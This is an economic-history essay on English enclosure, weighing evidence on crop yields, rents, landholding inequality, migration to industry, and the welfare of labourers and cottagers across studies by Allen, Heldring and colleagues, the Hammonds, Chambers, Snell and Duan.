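Wanting rent does not clear landowners of responsibility for lower wages. A tenant farmer pays his rent out of what is left after he has paid his workers, so if wages fall, his landlord can charge more. A landowner could therefore profit from ending his labourers' independence without ever having thought about it. When enclosure does not improve farming, all of the landowner's 33 units come out of what labour used to receive.

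The enclosure of Cotesbach in Leicestershire shows how a landlord who wanted higher rents could empty a village. John Quarles, a London merchant, took possession of the manor in about 1602 and offered the tenants new leases, which they refused because the rent was too high. After they refused a second offer, he began preparing to enclose the open fields. The tenants petitioned James I, who appointed three local landowners to investigate. All three had recently enclosed their own estates, and they found in Quarles's favour.

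Once Quarles had enclosed the land, the tenants could accept his leases or leave. Those who stayed paid about twice their old rent. Four years later, a royal commission on depopulation summoned him because the number of peasant households on the manor had fallen by half.

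## Did enclosure raise output, and who received the gain?

Rents usually rose after enclosure, but historians disagree about why. Enclosed land may have produced more, so that farmers could afford higher rents, or landlords may have taken a bigger share of what the land already produced. Estimates of the effect on wheat yields per acre range from a slight fall to a rise of about 50 per cent.

Supporters of enclosure had good reasons to expect better farming. Turnips and clover restored the soil and fed animals, so a farmer who grew them could leave less land fallow. But in an open field he needed his neighbours' agreement, or their sheep would eat his turnips. He also couldn't breed better animals while his herd mixed with everyone else's. Young wrote in 1808 that the open-field farmer was "in chains" and had to jog along like "a mere horse in a team". But the historian Joan Thirsk found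 the open-field system flexible and innovative, and many villages did agree to grow the new crops.

### Neighbouring parishes and rising rents

Young thought that two Cambridgeshire parishes, divided only by a hedgerow, proved that enclosure raised output. Childersley was enclosed, while Hardwicke still had open fields. He judged their soil "perfectly similar", yet Heldring and colleagues report that wheat yields were 50 per cent higher at Childersley. One pair of parishes is weak evidence, since Childersley may also have had richer farmers or more manure.

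Turner used evidence from many more places and put the gain in crop yields at about 25 per cent. Most of these studies compared open and enclosed parishes at the same date, so they can't show whether enclosure raised yields or whether owners had enclosed the better land first.

Rents offered another way to estimate the gain. Suppose a farm spends £100 a year, of which £30 is rent. After enclosure the rent doubles to £60, while wages and prices stay the same. The farmer can break even only if the same land, labour and equipment now produce £130 worth of goods, so productivity must have risen by 30 per cent. McCloskey (1972), in *The Enclosure of Open Fields*, estimated a gain of 7 per cent by this method. In 1989 McCloskey raised the figure to 30 per cent, using reports that rents had doubled, but acknowledged that it could be as low as 6.5 per cent.

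The calculation assumes that the old rent was the most the farmer could have paid. If the farmer had been making £30 a year in profit, the landlord could have doubled the rent without the farm producing any more.

### Allen's 231 farms

The best-known finding that enclosure did not improve farming is based on Young's own notes. He toured England between 1768 and 1770, recording the crops, animals, workers and rents of individual farms. *The Efficiency and Distributional Consequences of Eighteenth Century Enclosures* (Allen, 1982) analysed 231 of these farms, of which 159 were enclosed, 27 open and 45 partly open. Allen took each farm's revenue and subtracted the cost of everything except land, counting the farmer's own work at a labourer's wage. The *surplus* was the most the farmer could have paid for the land.

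| Average per acre | Open | Partly open | Enclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus | £2.16 | £1.62 | £1.00 |
| Rent | £0.73 | £0.57 | £0.65 |
| Tithes and local taxes | £0.21 | £0.17 | £0.12 |
| Left for the farmer | £1.22 | £0.88 | £0.24 |

Landlords took about a third of the surplus on open farms and about two-thirds on enclosed ones. Allen concluded that landlords let open-field land for much less than it was worth, and that charging its full value would roughly double the rent. Enclosure gave landlords the chance to charge full value, because nearly every act cancelled existing leases.

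Allen could only guess why landlords had accepted low rents. Some land may have been on long leases at customary rates. Because tenants chose the crops in an open-field village, landlords may also have encouraged them to adopt better methods by letting them keep part of the gain.

Although the open farms had a larger surplus, Allen found no reliable difference in efficiency between open and enclosed farms after allowing for common grazing, rainfall and warmth. The open farms' surplus per acre looked too high because their animals also grazed on commons, which the acreage left out. Young had not recorded the farms' grazing rights, so Allen estimated them from the number of sheep on farms in villages with a common.

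Wheat yielded 24.5 bushels an acre on the open farms and 22.5 on the enclosed ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Barley and oats also yielded more on the open farms, and those differences were too large to be due to chance. The new crops, turnips and clover, covered 23 per cent of the ploughland on enclosed farms and 13 per cent on open farms, so open-field farmers had begun to grow them too.

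The same data suggest that overgrazing did not ruin the commons. Allen estimated that the right to graze one sheep on a common added about 6 shillings a year to the rent of an acre. That is close to the 5.8 shillings a year that farmers made from a sheep kept there. If overgrazing had made the commons worthless, the right would have added nothing to the rent.

Allen's evidence has several weaknesses. Only 27 of the farms were fully open, and Allen had to use village averages for their yields. The farms were also not a random sample, because Young arranged much of one tour with landlords he met at the York races. But Young favoured enclosure, so any bias in his choice of farms would probably have made enclosed farms look better. Turner found it hard to trust Young's figures at all when they showed lower yields on enclosed land.

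The evidence that landlords gained at farmers' expense is also indirect. In the sample, farmers on enclosed land paid slightly less rent per acre than those on open farms, rather than twice as much. The two rents are hard to compare because the rent of an open farm also covered grazing on the common. Allen inferred from the farmers' large profits that there was room to raise rents, but he did not follow any village through its enclosure.

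Allen's sample also included no farms on the heaviest clays, where turnips would not grow, or in districts of permanent pasture. Enclosure may have helped more there, by letting owners drain the land or convert it to grass. In later work on the south Midlands, Allen found wheat yields just 1.9 per cent higher in enclosed parishes than in open ones.

### Why a simple comparison can mislead

Many parishes that never had an enclosure act were already partly or wholly enclosed, so comparing them with parishes enclosed by Parliament often means comparing enclosed land with other enclosed land. Yields in the two groups would be similar even if enclosure had greatly raised them in both.

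Heldring and colleagues tried to solve this problem with much more data, using wheat yields and land values from surveys that officials made for the Tithe Commutation Act of 1836. Their yield estimates cover about 3,641 parishes, 1,163 of which Parliament had enclosed between 1750 and 1830. In a simple comparison that allowed for soil and location, yields were only 3 per cent higher in the enclosed parishes.

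A better estimate requires an *instrument*, the economists' term for something that affected whether a parish enclosed but had no other connection with its wheat yields. The study's instrument was the leniency of the MPs on Parliament's committees. The MPs who judged a bill were mostly local and had some freedom in how strictly they applied the rules. A parish in an area with lenient MPs was therefore more likely to get its act, and its landowners had more reason to apply.

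Nobody kept full lists of who sat on these committees, and a parish that never petitioned had no committee. Heldring and colleagues therefore calculated, for each parish, the share of petitions that had succeeded among the 350 nearest parishes, excluding the parish's own petitions.

Suppose 70 per cent of nearby petitions succeeded in one area and 90 per cent in another. According to the study's estimates, a parish in the second area was 11.6 percentage points more likely to enclose, and average yields there were about 5.2 per cent higher. If enclosure explains the whole difference in yields, the extra 11 or 12 enclosed parishes in every 100 must have raised the average for all 100 by 5.2 per cent. That requires a gain of about 45 per cent in each of them (5.2 divided by 0.116).

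### Which parishes gained 45 per cent?

The 45 per cent figure applies only to parishes whose enclosure depended on their chances in Parliament. A village whose lord had hedged all the land in 1650 would not have petitioned even under the most lenient committee. Another village might have kept petitioning until it succeeded, however strict the MPs were. The committee did not affect whether either village enclosed, so the comparison can't measure how enclosure affected their yields.

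Heldring and colleagues regard the parishes their estimate covers as the ones that matter, since Parliament's procedure was meant for places that could not easily enclose without it. These parishes probably had more open land left, and so more to gain. Heldring and colleagues also estimated how the gain varied between parishes more and less likely to enclose, and used this to calculate the average gain across all parishes.

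According to the paper's introduction, the average effects are 75 to 78 per cent below the main estimates, which implies that yields rose by about 11 per cent. In the appendix, the same percentages are shares of the gap between the simple comparison and the main estimate, which would make the average rise about 14 per cent. Both figures depend partly on extrapolation, because the data contain few enclosed parishes of the kind least likely to enclose.

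The main estimate, a 45 per cent rise in wheat yields, is also imprecise. With the most cautious margin of error, the gain could be anywhere from about 8 to 82 per cent. The estimates for barley and oats were 19 and 15 per cent, and neither was clearly different from zero, partly because fewer parishes had data on these crops. But barley grew in the same rotation as wheat, so if better rotations had raised wheat yields by 45 per cent, one would expect a large rise in barley yields too.

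Other evidence also suggests some improvement. Enclosed parishes grew more turnips, were more likely to use a four-course rotation of wheat, barley, clover and turnips, and had fewer bad roads. Their residents also took out slightly more patents for farming inventions. These are mostly small differences from simple comparisons, so they make a gain in yields more plausible but do not show how large it was.

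### Doubts about the instrument

The estimate is reliable only if the success of nearby petitions affected a parish's yields solely by making enclosure more likely. That assumption could fail if, for example, better-organised landowners in some counties both drafted better bills and ran better farms. Heldring and colleagues checked several earlier conditions, including taxable wealth in 1525, suitability for wheat and the share of well-off farmers around 1700. None was related to the success of nearby petitions.

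The economic historian William Summerhill, in *Comment on Heldring, Robinson, and Vollmer (HRV)*, raised two statistical objections to an earlier version of the study. Neighbouring parishes tend to resemble each other, so the 3,641 parishes provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated parishes would, and the margin of error may be wider than reported. Summerhill also questioned using nearby parishes as the instrument, since anything neighbours share could affect both their petitions and their wheat yields.

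Heldring and colleagues tested this by leaving out the closest parishes. Leaving out about 100 of the 350 did not change the result much, but the effect fell to zero as they left out more. That may only be because distant parishes had different MPs. It also means the result depends on the parish's wider neighbourhood, which is where Summerhill saw the problem.

The tithe surveys also omit many enclosed parishes, because many enclosure acts abolished tithes and the surveyors of 1836 usually recorded no yields where no tithes remained. Where an act had affected only part of a parish, they often surveyed only the rest. Leaving out parishes that had exchanged their tithes at enclosure barely changed the estimate. But most of the parishes missing from the surveys were in the Midlands, where parliamentary enclosure was especially common.

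Summerhill suggested that Allen was right about the Midlands but that the Midlands were not typical of England. The two sets of findings are compatible if enclosure raised yields only a little in the Midlands and more elsewhere. In that case, the 45 per cent figure would not apply to Northamptonshire, a Midland county where historians have the best evidence on who lost from enclosure.

The figures here come from the May 2024 version of the study by Heldring and colleagues, who presented a draft in January 2021 and issued a working paper in 2022. The results have been fairly stable across versions. In an earlier one, which the Hoover Institution summarised, yields rose by 44 per cent.

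### Were the higher rents worth the cost?

Clark (1998), in *Commons Sense*, argued that owners left common fields open for centuries because enclosure generally did not pay before 1750. Then prices changed, private fields became slightly more efficient, and owners responded quickly to "modest profits". Clark noted that the usual estimates of the gain implied owners had wasted 15 per cent of their potential income for generations, and concluded that such large gains existed only in the imagination of "wild-eyed" reformers.

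Heldring and colleagues think instead that the need for unanimous consent had blocked profitable enclosures. Both explanations could be partly right, since a change in prices would not lead to enclosure in a village where one owner still refused.

Clark had also collected the rents that charities received for their land. Heldring and colleagues used these records to compare the change in rent on plots that Parliament enclosed with the change on other plots over the same decades. They measured each plot against its own past, which avoids comparing good land with bad. Before enclosure, rents on the two groups had moved similarly. Afterwards, rents on the enclosed plots rose by about £0.25 an acre more than on the others, or 25 per cent of the average rent.

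A 25 per cent rise in rent implies a productivity gain of only about 7.5 per cent by McCloskey's method. Heldring and colleagues prefer their estimate for yields because it includes the effects of new investment and methods that followed enclosure. But that investment costs money, so a farm could harvest much more wheat without becoming much more profitable. The estimates also cover different land, since the rents come from charity plots in general and the 45 per cent yield estimate applies only to parishes whose enclosure depended on Parliament.

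A rent rise of £0.25 an acre would have been a poor return, about 2 per cent a year, if enclosure cost £12 an acre, the average that Heldring and colleagues accept. At £3 an acre, the figure some earlier historians favoured, the return would have been about 8 per cent. Heldring and colleagues argue reasonably that owners would not have paid such high costs unless they expected large gains, but their own figures suggest that many owners were either disappointed or paid much less than £12. Charities may also have been slower than other landlords to raise their rents.

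### How much more unequal did landholding become?

Heldring and colleagues measured inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person in a large group owns everything. Suppose that in a parish of 100 owners and tenants, three own 60 per cent of the land by value, in equal shares, and the other 97 divide the rest equally. The Gini coefficient is then 0.60 minus 0.03, or 0.57. If the three increase their share to 82 per cent, it rises to 0.79.

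That is a rise of 0.22, or 22 points, which is what Heldring and colleagues found for the parishes whose enclosure depended on Parliament. The average across all parishes in the data was 0.74. As with yields, the estimated effect on a typical parish was much smaller, between 5 and 8 points, and the simple comparison showed a difference of 4 points.

The calculation includes tenants who owned no land but excludes labourers who neither owned nor rented any. It therefore measures how ownership changed among people who owned or rented land, not the gap between landowners and labourers.

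When small owners sold up to avoid the costs of enclosure, the largest owner was a likely buyer. J. M. Martin found land purchases recorded in at least 55 of 133 enclosure awards in Warwickshire. In 34 of the awards, the main landowner had bought land. At Little Brickhill in Buckinghamshire, the number of owners fell sharply in the year before the act, as George Henry Rose of Westminster bought up land and the manor, so a count of owners that began with the act would miss those sales.

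### Did enclosure send workers to the factories?

Marx argued that enclosure drove people off the land and so supplied workers for industry. The historian J. D. Chambers disputed this in 1953 because he thought the evidence did not fit. Much of the later debate was about whether enclosed villages lost people. That is hard to settle for a period of rapid population growth, because many people could leave a village even as its population grew.

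In 1978 the economic historian Nicholas Crafts used the 1841 census and found a small county-level link between parliamentary enclosure and people moving away. Allen concluded in 1992 that the south Midlands had not supplied workers to the new factories, which were mostly in the north. Heldring and colleagues reported in a 2021 draft that enclosed parishes had lower population density, which at least suggests that some people left.

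In the 2024 version of their paper, Heldring and colleagues compared the birthplace and residence of everyone in the 1851 census. Migrants from parishes enclosed by Parliament were more likely to have gone to Lancashire, Cheshire or the West Riding of Yorkshire, the centres of the new industry. About 5 per cent of parishes sent an especially large share of their migrants there, and enclosed parishes were 3 percentage points more likely to be in this group.

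But these migrants were not noticeably more likely than others to work in manufacturing, even when they had gone north. Most people moved only a short distance. Parliament had enclosed nearly half the parishes in the north and Midlands but only about a quarter in the south-west, so enclosed villages were already closer to the industrial towns. Marx may have been right that enclosure pushed people out, but there is little sign in the census that it pushed them into factories in particular.

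The 1851 census also came too late to provide much evidence about the first great burst of parliamentary enclosure, because someone who left a village as an adult in the 1770s would almost certainly have been dead by then. Some people may have found industrial work without leaving their village. Manufacturing employed about 3 per cent of men in the average rural parish in 1831, and the share was between 1 and 1.4 percentage points higher in parishes enclosed by Parliament.

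The migration results also give a reason to doubt the instrument. Using the success of nearby petitions, the authors estimate that enclosure made a parish 59 percentage points more likely to be one of the main sources of migrants to the industrial north. That is a very large effect, since only 5 per cent of parishes were in this group. The authors attribute its size to the kind of parish the instrument covers and to how they defined the group. But petitions may have succeeded more often near the industrial towns, in which case the instrument partly measures location. The authors adjusted for location, but if the adjustment was not enough, the 45 per cent estimate for wheat could be wrong for the same reason.

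### Who gained?

By almost every account, landowners gained from enclosure because they received the higher rents. Their gain after costs is less certain, especially for smallholders. Private ownership also made it easier to borrow, since an owner could offer the land as security, but this had its own risks. Ifergane, Ray and colleagues (2026) found in *Land Reforms in Developing Financial Markets* that enclosing common waste led to more bankruptcies, mostly among people in industrial trades, while enclosing open fields led to fewer.

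Tithe owners did particularly well. They received 17.4 per cent of the land redistributed by the Warwickshire awards and about 20 per cent in Buckinghamshire. On the open farms Allen studied, tithes and local taxes together took only about a tenth of the surplus, while a fifth of the land, let at its full value, would have brought in roughly twice as much. At West Haddon in Northamptonshire, Thomas Whitfield had 262 acres and the tithes before enclosure. Afterwards he had 600 acres, about a quarter of the parish.

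Tenant farmers may have lost. In Allen's figures, the average open-field farmer had 247 acres and made about £300 a year beyond the value of his own work, while the average farmer on enclosed land had 274 acres and made about £65. Some of that gap came from differences in land, so enclosure would not have cost a tenant all of it. But once his lease was cancelled, he had to match what other farmers would pay for the farm. If he found a way to grow more wheat, the landlord could ask for most of the gain in the next lease. Farmers who owned their land kept both the extra crop and the rent.

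Consumers gained only if enclosure increased the supply of food. If Allen's findings held everywhere, it produced no extra wheat. About a third of English parishes enclosed by act. If their yields rose by the average of 11 to 14 per cent, and they grew a third of the country's wheat, the national harvest was about 4 or 5 per cent larger. If yields in all of them rose by 45 per cent, it was 15 per cent larger. Either increase would have built up over some eighty years and kept bread somewhat cheaper than it would otherwise have been.

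Labourers also bought bread, so they could benefit from higher output. But in Baker and Conning's example, even a 45 per cent rise would leave those who had shared freely in the commons just short of breaking even.

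## Did enclosure leave labouring people worse off?

Enclosure probably made families poorer if they had kept a cow on the common or farmed a few acres. Most labourers had done neither, and historians still disagree about whether enclosure helped or harmed them. Bread became much more expensive during the main decades of parliamentary enclosure, but prices rose everywhere, including in villages that had lost their commons centuries earlier.

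### The Hammonds, Slater and Thompson

The classic case against enclosure is *The Village Labourer*, which J. L. and Barbara Hammond published in 1911. The Hammonds argued that a labourer in an open village earned wages but also provided for some of his own needs. He had free fuel and perhaps a cow, and his wife and children earned money from work at home. After enclosure he had to buy, on bad terms, what he had once produced. His flour passed from farmer to miller to dealer to shopkeeper before reaching him. Nathaniel Kent reckoned that the dealer or baker took at least 10 per cent.

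Wages did not make up for this. Hammond and Hammond cited three comparisons of pay with prices. The last column shows what each implies.

| Source | Period | Prices | Wages | What a day's pay could buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nathaniel Kent, writing in 1796 | Previous 40 to 50 years | Provisions up 60% | Up 25% | Down 22% |
| Report on Bedfordshire | 1730–50 to 1802–6 | Bread: 2s a day needed to buy as much as before | 1s 6d a day | Down 25% |
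| Hermann Levy, economist | 1760 to 1813 | Wheat up 130% | Up 60% | Down 30% |

All three comparisons show a large fall, but two of them start or end in a decade of extreme wheat prices. *Labour and The Enclosures of the Industrial Revolution Era in England* (Munro, 2012) reproduces wheat prices that, between 1600 and 1819, were lowest in the 1740s and highest in the 1810s. A comparison that starts in the 1740s or ends in the 1810s will make the fall look steeper than the long-run trend. None of the three compares enclosed villages with open ones.

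The Hammonds treated labourers who kept a cow as typical, but Shaw-Taylor later found that most labourers had no grazing rights. Rosenman's *On Enclosure Acts and the Commons* describes the happy, prosperous village of independent farmers as an idealised picture of England. The Hammonds' account of what a cow-keeping family lost can still be right, even if there were fewer such families than they thought.

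Slater (1907), in *The English Peasantry and the Enclosure of Common Fields*, had already accepted that enclosure greatly increased the country's output, but he held that it uprooted small farmers and multiplied the number of landless labourers. He wanted the state to restore "independent access to the soil", so he had a political reason to stress what villagers had lost, but his concession about output did not help that cause.

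In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson complained that economic historians treated working people as "a labour force, as migrants, or as the data for statistical series". He thought this approach had some validity but hid what people had done and wanted for themselves. An average could rise while people's lives got worse by standards they cared about. A labourer might earn a little more after enclosure and still resent having to ask a farmer for work every week of the year.

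### Chambers and Mingay on population and work

J. D. Chambers thought the Hammonds had blamed the wrong cause. In his 1953 article he argued that "a proletariat was coming into being by the natural increase of the peasant population". Snell (1985), in *Enclosure and employment*, quotes this passage and says Chambers's view had since become "a virtual orthodoxy".

Population growth could have made more people dependent on wages even without enclosure. Suppose a cottager with a common right for two cows has three children who live to adulthood. One inherits the cottage and the right, and the other two have to work for wages. England's population grew by about half between 1750 and 1800, so there were many more such children but no additional common land.

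Chambers also argued that improved farming kept these people in work. Turnips needed hoeing in summer, and the animals that ate them needed feeding in winter. Newly enclosed land needed hedges, ditches and roads. He and G. E. Mingay developed this case in a 1966 book on the agricultural revolution. Mingay also argued that the number of small owner-farmers had fallen fastest in the century before the Industrial Revolution, which would mean that parliamentary enclosure caused less of the decline. Munro points out that the decline of owner-farmers is a separate question from what happened to small tenants.

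Robert Allen's estimates of the number of people working on farms in England and Wales, which Munro reprints, give Chambers some support.

| | 1700 | 1800 | 1851 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 595,000 | 628,000 | 971,000 |
| Women | 505,000 | 426,000 | 409,000 |
| Boys | 433,000 | 351,000 | 144,000 |

Farms employed only 6 per cent more men in 1800 than in 1700, so they absorbed few of the extra people born in the late eighteenth century. Most of the growth in men's employment came after 1800. The number of women and boys working on farms fell by 41 per cent between 1700 and 1851, although the real fall was probably smaller, because the census missed much of women's work. These headcounts also don't measure how regular the work was, since a man who worked twenty weeks of the year counts the same as one who worked fifty.

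It is also unclear how many of the men's jobs were due to enclosure. Chambers himself credited improved farming, and he found high employment in both enclosed and open parishes that had adopted it. Other estimates by Allen, also in Munro, show the same labour per acre on open and enclosed grain farms in 1800. On the open farms, labour per acre had fallen by about a fifth since 1700. If these figures are right, enclosure made little difference to the number of jobs on land that stayed under corn.

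Enclosure greatly changed the amount of work available where the new owners changed what they grew. At Kibworth Beauchamp in Leicestershire, owners enclosed 3,600 acres around 1780 and turned the cornfields into pasture. Sir Frederic Eden accepted that a third or a quarter of the old workforce could now do all the work. Ploughing up a northern moor for corn during the wars with France would have had the opposite effect. Chambers's argument therefore fits the wartime enclosures better than the Midland enclosures of the 1760s and 1770s, many of which were for pasture.

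Other writers have doubted whether the jobs existed. According to *Parliamentary Enclosure and Uprooted Labor*, Chambers had too little evidence to show that the growing population of enclosed villages found work on farm improvements. People may have stayed because they had nowhere better to go.

In his work on rents, Allen argued that enclosure mostly transferred income from farmers to landlords. If he was right, the optimists' case is weaker still, because enclosure created little new wealth from which farmers could have paid more men or higher wages.

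Chambers accepted that the commons had protected labourers from complete dependence on wages and that enclosure removed this protection, which he called a "thin and squalid curtain."

### Snell on seasonal unemployment

K. D. M. Snell questioned whether work had become more regular. His main evidence came from settlement examinations, thousands of which survive. Under the poor law, a person's place of settlement was the parish responsible for supporting him. An unmarried worker could gain a settlement in a new parish by completing a year's hiring there. When a newcomer fell into need, magistrates questioned him about where he had worked, for how long and often for what wage.

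Snell used the wages to trace the pay of farm servants, mostly young, unmarried people hired by the year and living in the farmer's house. He used the month of each examination to estimate when people had lost their work. He found that unemployment in the south and east became more seasonal, and he argued that enclosure had made this worse. A man might have plenty of work at harvest and none in January, when he most needed the fuel and food he used to get from the common.

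*Greater Land Size but also Inequality?* (Duan 2024) reports Snell's finding that women in the east had once shared in the harvest but later worked mainly at weeding and haymaking, which came earlier in the year and paid less. Female servants' wages fell between 1770 and 1790 while men's rose, and men's wages rose faster than women's between 1800 and 1815.

The examinations have several weaknesses as evidence:

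- They record people who needed help, or whom parish officers expected to need it. A labourer who was never out of work might never appear.
- The date shows when magistrates questioned someone, which could be weeks after he lost his job.
- The wages are those of yearly servants, while most married labourers worked by the day or week.
- Some of the parishes were near towns. Duan left out Snell's wages for this reason, because some of the women may have been household servants and not farm workers.

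Servants also received food and lodging, which the cash wage omits. Duan estimates that between the 1790s and the 1800s, cash rose from 60 to 65 per cent of male servants' total pay and slipped from 57 to 56 per cent of female servants'. That change alone would make women's cash wages fall by about 9 per cent relative to men's, even if women's total pay had kept pace with men's. The two shares moved almost together between the 1770s and 1780s, so this objection weakens Snell's finding for the years after 1800 but not his earlier one.

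Even if Snell was right about seasonal unemployment, enclosure was only one possible cause. Farmers had other reasons to stop hiring by the year. High food prices made it more expensive to board a servant. Many farmers also hired for 51 weeks instead of 52, so that the worker could not gain a settlement and claim poor relief from the parish. These pressures applied in unenclosed villages too.

The switch from the sickle to the scythe is another rival explanation for women's lost harvest work. The scythe was heavier, and farmers usually gave it to men. But the switch took more than a century, and it can't explain why women lost work on farms that never used the scythe for harvest.

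### Did enclosure lower women's pay?

Duan tested whether women's pay fell further behind men's when and where more enclosure was taking place. Duan used pay records from 37 counties between 1750 and 1850, grouped into 109 observations by county and period.

On average, women earned about 73 per cent of men's pay in 1750–70 and about 36 per cent in 1796–1824. Enclosure accounted for about 2 of the 36 percentage points lost, or 6 per cent of the fall. This share ranged from 1.5 to 7.2 per cent when Duan changed the assumption about men's working days or left out an unusually high figure from Bedfordshire.

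The starting figure of 73 per cent is doubtful, because it rests on six observations, all from the north. The economic historian Joyce Burnette, who used farm accounts, found a much smaller fall, from 60 per cent in the 1740s to 46 per cent in the late 1840s. If her figures are right, the same 2 percentage points would be about 15 per cent of the fall.

The measure of enclosure is a bigger weakness. It puts every county at zero in 1750 and at 100 per cent by the mid-nineteenth century, so it records when a county enclosed its remaining open land but not how much there was. Kent, where Parliament enclosed very little, counts for as much as Northamptonshire, where it enclosed more than half the county. A test like this could easily miss a large effect confined to the most heavily enclosed counties.

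The result suggests that most of the national decline in women's relative pay had other causes, the most likely being the spinning machine. Many rural women had earned more from spinning at home than from farm work, and those who lost that income to the machines looked for work in the fields. Farmers then had more women to choose from and less reason to pay them well.

Regional studies also differ on women's field work. Women in the south-east seem to have lost harvest work, while historians of the south-west, the Midlands and the north have found little change in the kinds of field work women did. In Kent, women kept working in specialist crops.

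### Real wages and days of work

The best-known wage series for Britain differ on how much living standards improved in this period. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson concluded in 1983 that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein, who used different prices and allowed for unemployment and the number of dependants, concluded in 1998 that the average working-class family's living standard rose by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Both series cover workers in general, so wages in factory towns could hide what was happening to farm labourers in Suffolk. On Lindert and Williamson's figures, most of the improvement came after the busiest periods of parliamentary enclosure had ended.

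A labourer's yearly earnings depended on the number of days he worked as well as his day wage, and estimates of the days worked also differ. Duan sets out three estimates for men in agriculture.

| | Earlier figure | Around 1800 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and van der Werf | 280 days (1771) | about 300 | +7% |
| Allen and Weisdorf | 260 days (1750) | about 310 | +19% |
| Voth | 231 days (1750) | 343 | +48% |

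A man whose daily pay just kept up with prices would have been 7 per cent better off by the first estimate and 48 per cent by the last. The last estimate, 343 working days a year, is hard to take literally because it leaves fewer days off than there are Sundays. It was converted from hours at ten hours a day, so it partly reflects longer working days. Voth's figure also falls back to 276 days by 1830.

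Men may have worked more days because they had to, though Chambers could cite these figures as evidence of steadier work. Allen and Jacob Weisdorf thought it unlikely that rural families were working harder to buy more goods. If a labourer worked every day of the year, as John Bishton had hoped, his recorded earnings would rise, even though he had lost the time he once spent tending his own cow or cutting turf.

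The rise in days worked is also consistent with the seasonal unemployment Snell describes. A farmer's regular men might work nearly all year, while the extra men he hired for the harvest had no work in winter.

A family's income could fall even while the husband's pay rose. Suppose he earns £20 a year, and his wife works a third as many days at 60 per cent of his daily pay. She earns £4, and the family has £24. If his pay rises by 5 per cent, to £21, while hers falls to 46 per cent of his, she earns about £3 4s and the family is only 1 per cent better off. If she also loses half her days of work, the family is 6 per cent worse off. The 60 and 46 per cent figures are Burnette's, and the others are illustrative.

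Such losses were probably common. In a set of family budgets from this period, 35 per cent of wives worked full time and another 25 per cent occasionally. The fall in the number of boys working on farms must also have cost many families a child's wage, particularly after 1800.

### What a fair comparison would need

Even a perfect series of family earnings would not settle the argument, because it would omit milk, fuel and food from the common. It would also not separate the effects of enclosure from those of other changes in the same years. The price of wheat rose by about 160 per cent between the 1750s and the 1810s, through a run of bad harvests and two decades of war. The population was growing, and spinning was moving from cottages to factories. The Hammonds acknowledged the loss of spinning, saying that one revolution had taken the labourer's possessions while another took his family's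 earnings, but their account of poverty in 1795 includes the effects of both.

To isolate the effect of enclosure, a historian would need to compare parishes that enclosed with similar parishes that did not, before and after the same date. Suppose family incomes fell from £24 to £20 over twenty years in an enclosed parish, and from £24 to £22 in a similar open parish. Prices, war and the loss of spinning affected both parishes, so they would account for £2 of the fall in the enclosed parish, and enclosure would account for the other £2.

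The comparison would have to count the produce of the common as income. It would also have to separate smallholders, cottagers and labourers, since a gain for one group could hide a loss for another. It would have to follow the people who left, because a village's average income rises when its poorest families move away, even if nobody who stays is any richer. Parishes whose enclosure bills narrowly failed would make a good comparison group, because landowners there had also wanted to enclose.

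Neeson's study of Northamptonshire comes closest to this design, but it measures who kept their land, not what families lived on. Spending on poor relief is easier to find than family income, but it is ambiguous. A parish might spend more because its people had become poorer or because its officers had become more generous.

### Income

The pessimists have the better evidence for families who had grazing. In the family budget for a low-wage county around 1790, the cow and the free fuel were together worth £4 8s a year. A man earning £18 4s would have needed a 24 per cent rise in real earnings to replace them. His earnings would have risen that much only under the highest of the three estimates of working days, and he would have had to work 50 per cent more days.

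A labourer who had cut fuel on the common but grazed nothing would have needed a rise in earnings of about 10 per cent. The extra days of work would cover that on two of the three estimates. He might have been better off in a district where enclosure brought more land under corn, or near a northern town where factories competed for workers. In a Midland village that switched to pasture, he probably lost both his fuel and some of his work. Neither side has shown which of these cases was more common.

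Smallholders who sold their land received money for it, so how much they lost depended on the price and on what they did next. Tenants had no land to sell, and one who gave up his farm and became a labourer almost certainly ended up with a lower income.

People's heights are indirect evidence of how well they ate. Duan cites research by Sara Horrell and Deborah Oxley, which found that losing common land worsened the diet of farm workers' families and made them shorter. This supports the pessimists, and heights also reflect the milk people drank, which wage series leave out.

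### Security

Snell's evidence supports the pessimists' view of the south and east, where labourers were most likely to be out of work for part of the year. The optimists have a better case in the north, where yearly hiring lasted longer and industry offered other jobs. Most of the dispute is about how far enclosure caused the change, since high food prices and the settlement laws also discouraged farmers from hiring by the year.

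Wherever they lived, families who had relied on a cow or free turf to get through a spell without work lost that protection at enclosure.

The settlement laws could make unemployment worse by keeping people in villages that had no work. A labourer who wanted to look for a job elsewhere often needed a certificate from his own parish promising to take responsibility for him, and many parishes refused to issue them. The Hammonds thought this trapped the surplus workers of places like Kibworth Beauchamp. John Howlett, a writer of the time, argued that Sheffield, Birmingham and Manchester could not have grown as they did if the laws had stopped people from moving. The laws probably deterred a married man with children more than a single man of twenty, whom a parish was less likely to end up supporting.

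### Independence

Both sides largely agree that enclosure made commoners more dependent on employers. Bishton welcomed this dependence, the Hammonds deplored it, and *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, lists it among the results of enclosure. Chambers concedes the same point with his "curtain". This is the pessimists' best-supported claim, because supporters of enclosure had no reason to invent a loss that its critics would use against them.

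The claim that enclosure left people worse off applies to cottagers with a cow, to smallholders who had worked for others only part of the time, and to landless people in places with an open common, such as the house-dwellers of Burton Latimer. Enclosure changed little for a labourer in Weston Turville who had no grazing and bought his fuel, because he already depended on wages.

The Hammonds went further and said that the labourer had lost a share in governing his village. This claim is less convincing, because manor court juries had often kept poorer people off the common pasture. Enclosure did abolish the paid posts of men such as the pinder, who looked after stray animals, and Parliament did not compensate them.

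### The next generation

The Hammonds called the commons "the patrimony of the poor" and thought that their loss harmed children even more than parents, because an owner who sold his plot for £5 could spend the money in a year, whereas a common right would have passed to his heirs. They also quote a villager in the *Annals of Agriculture* who asks, "If I am sober, shall I have land for a cow?" He saw no point in saving when there was nothing within his reach to save for.

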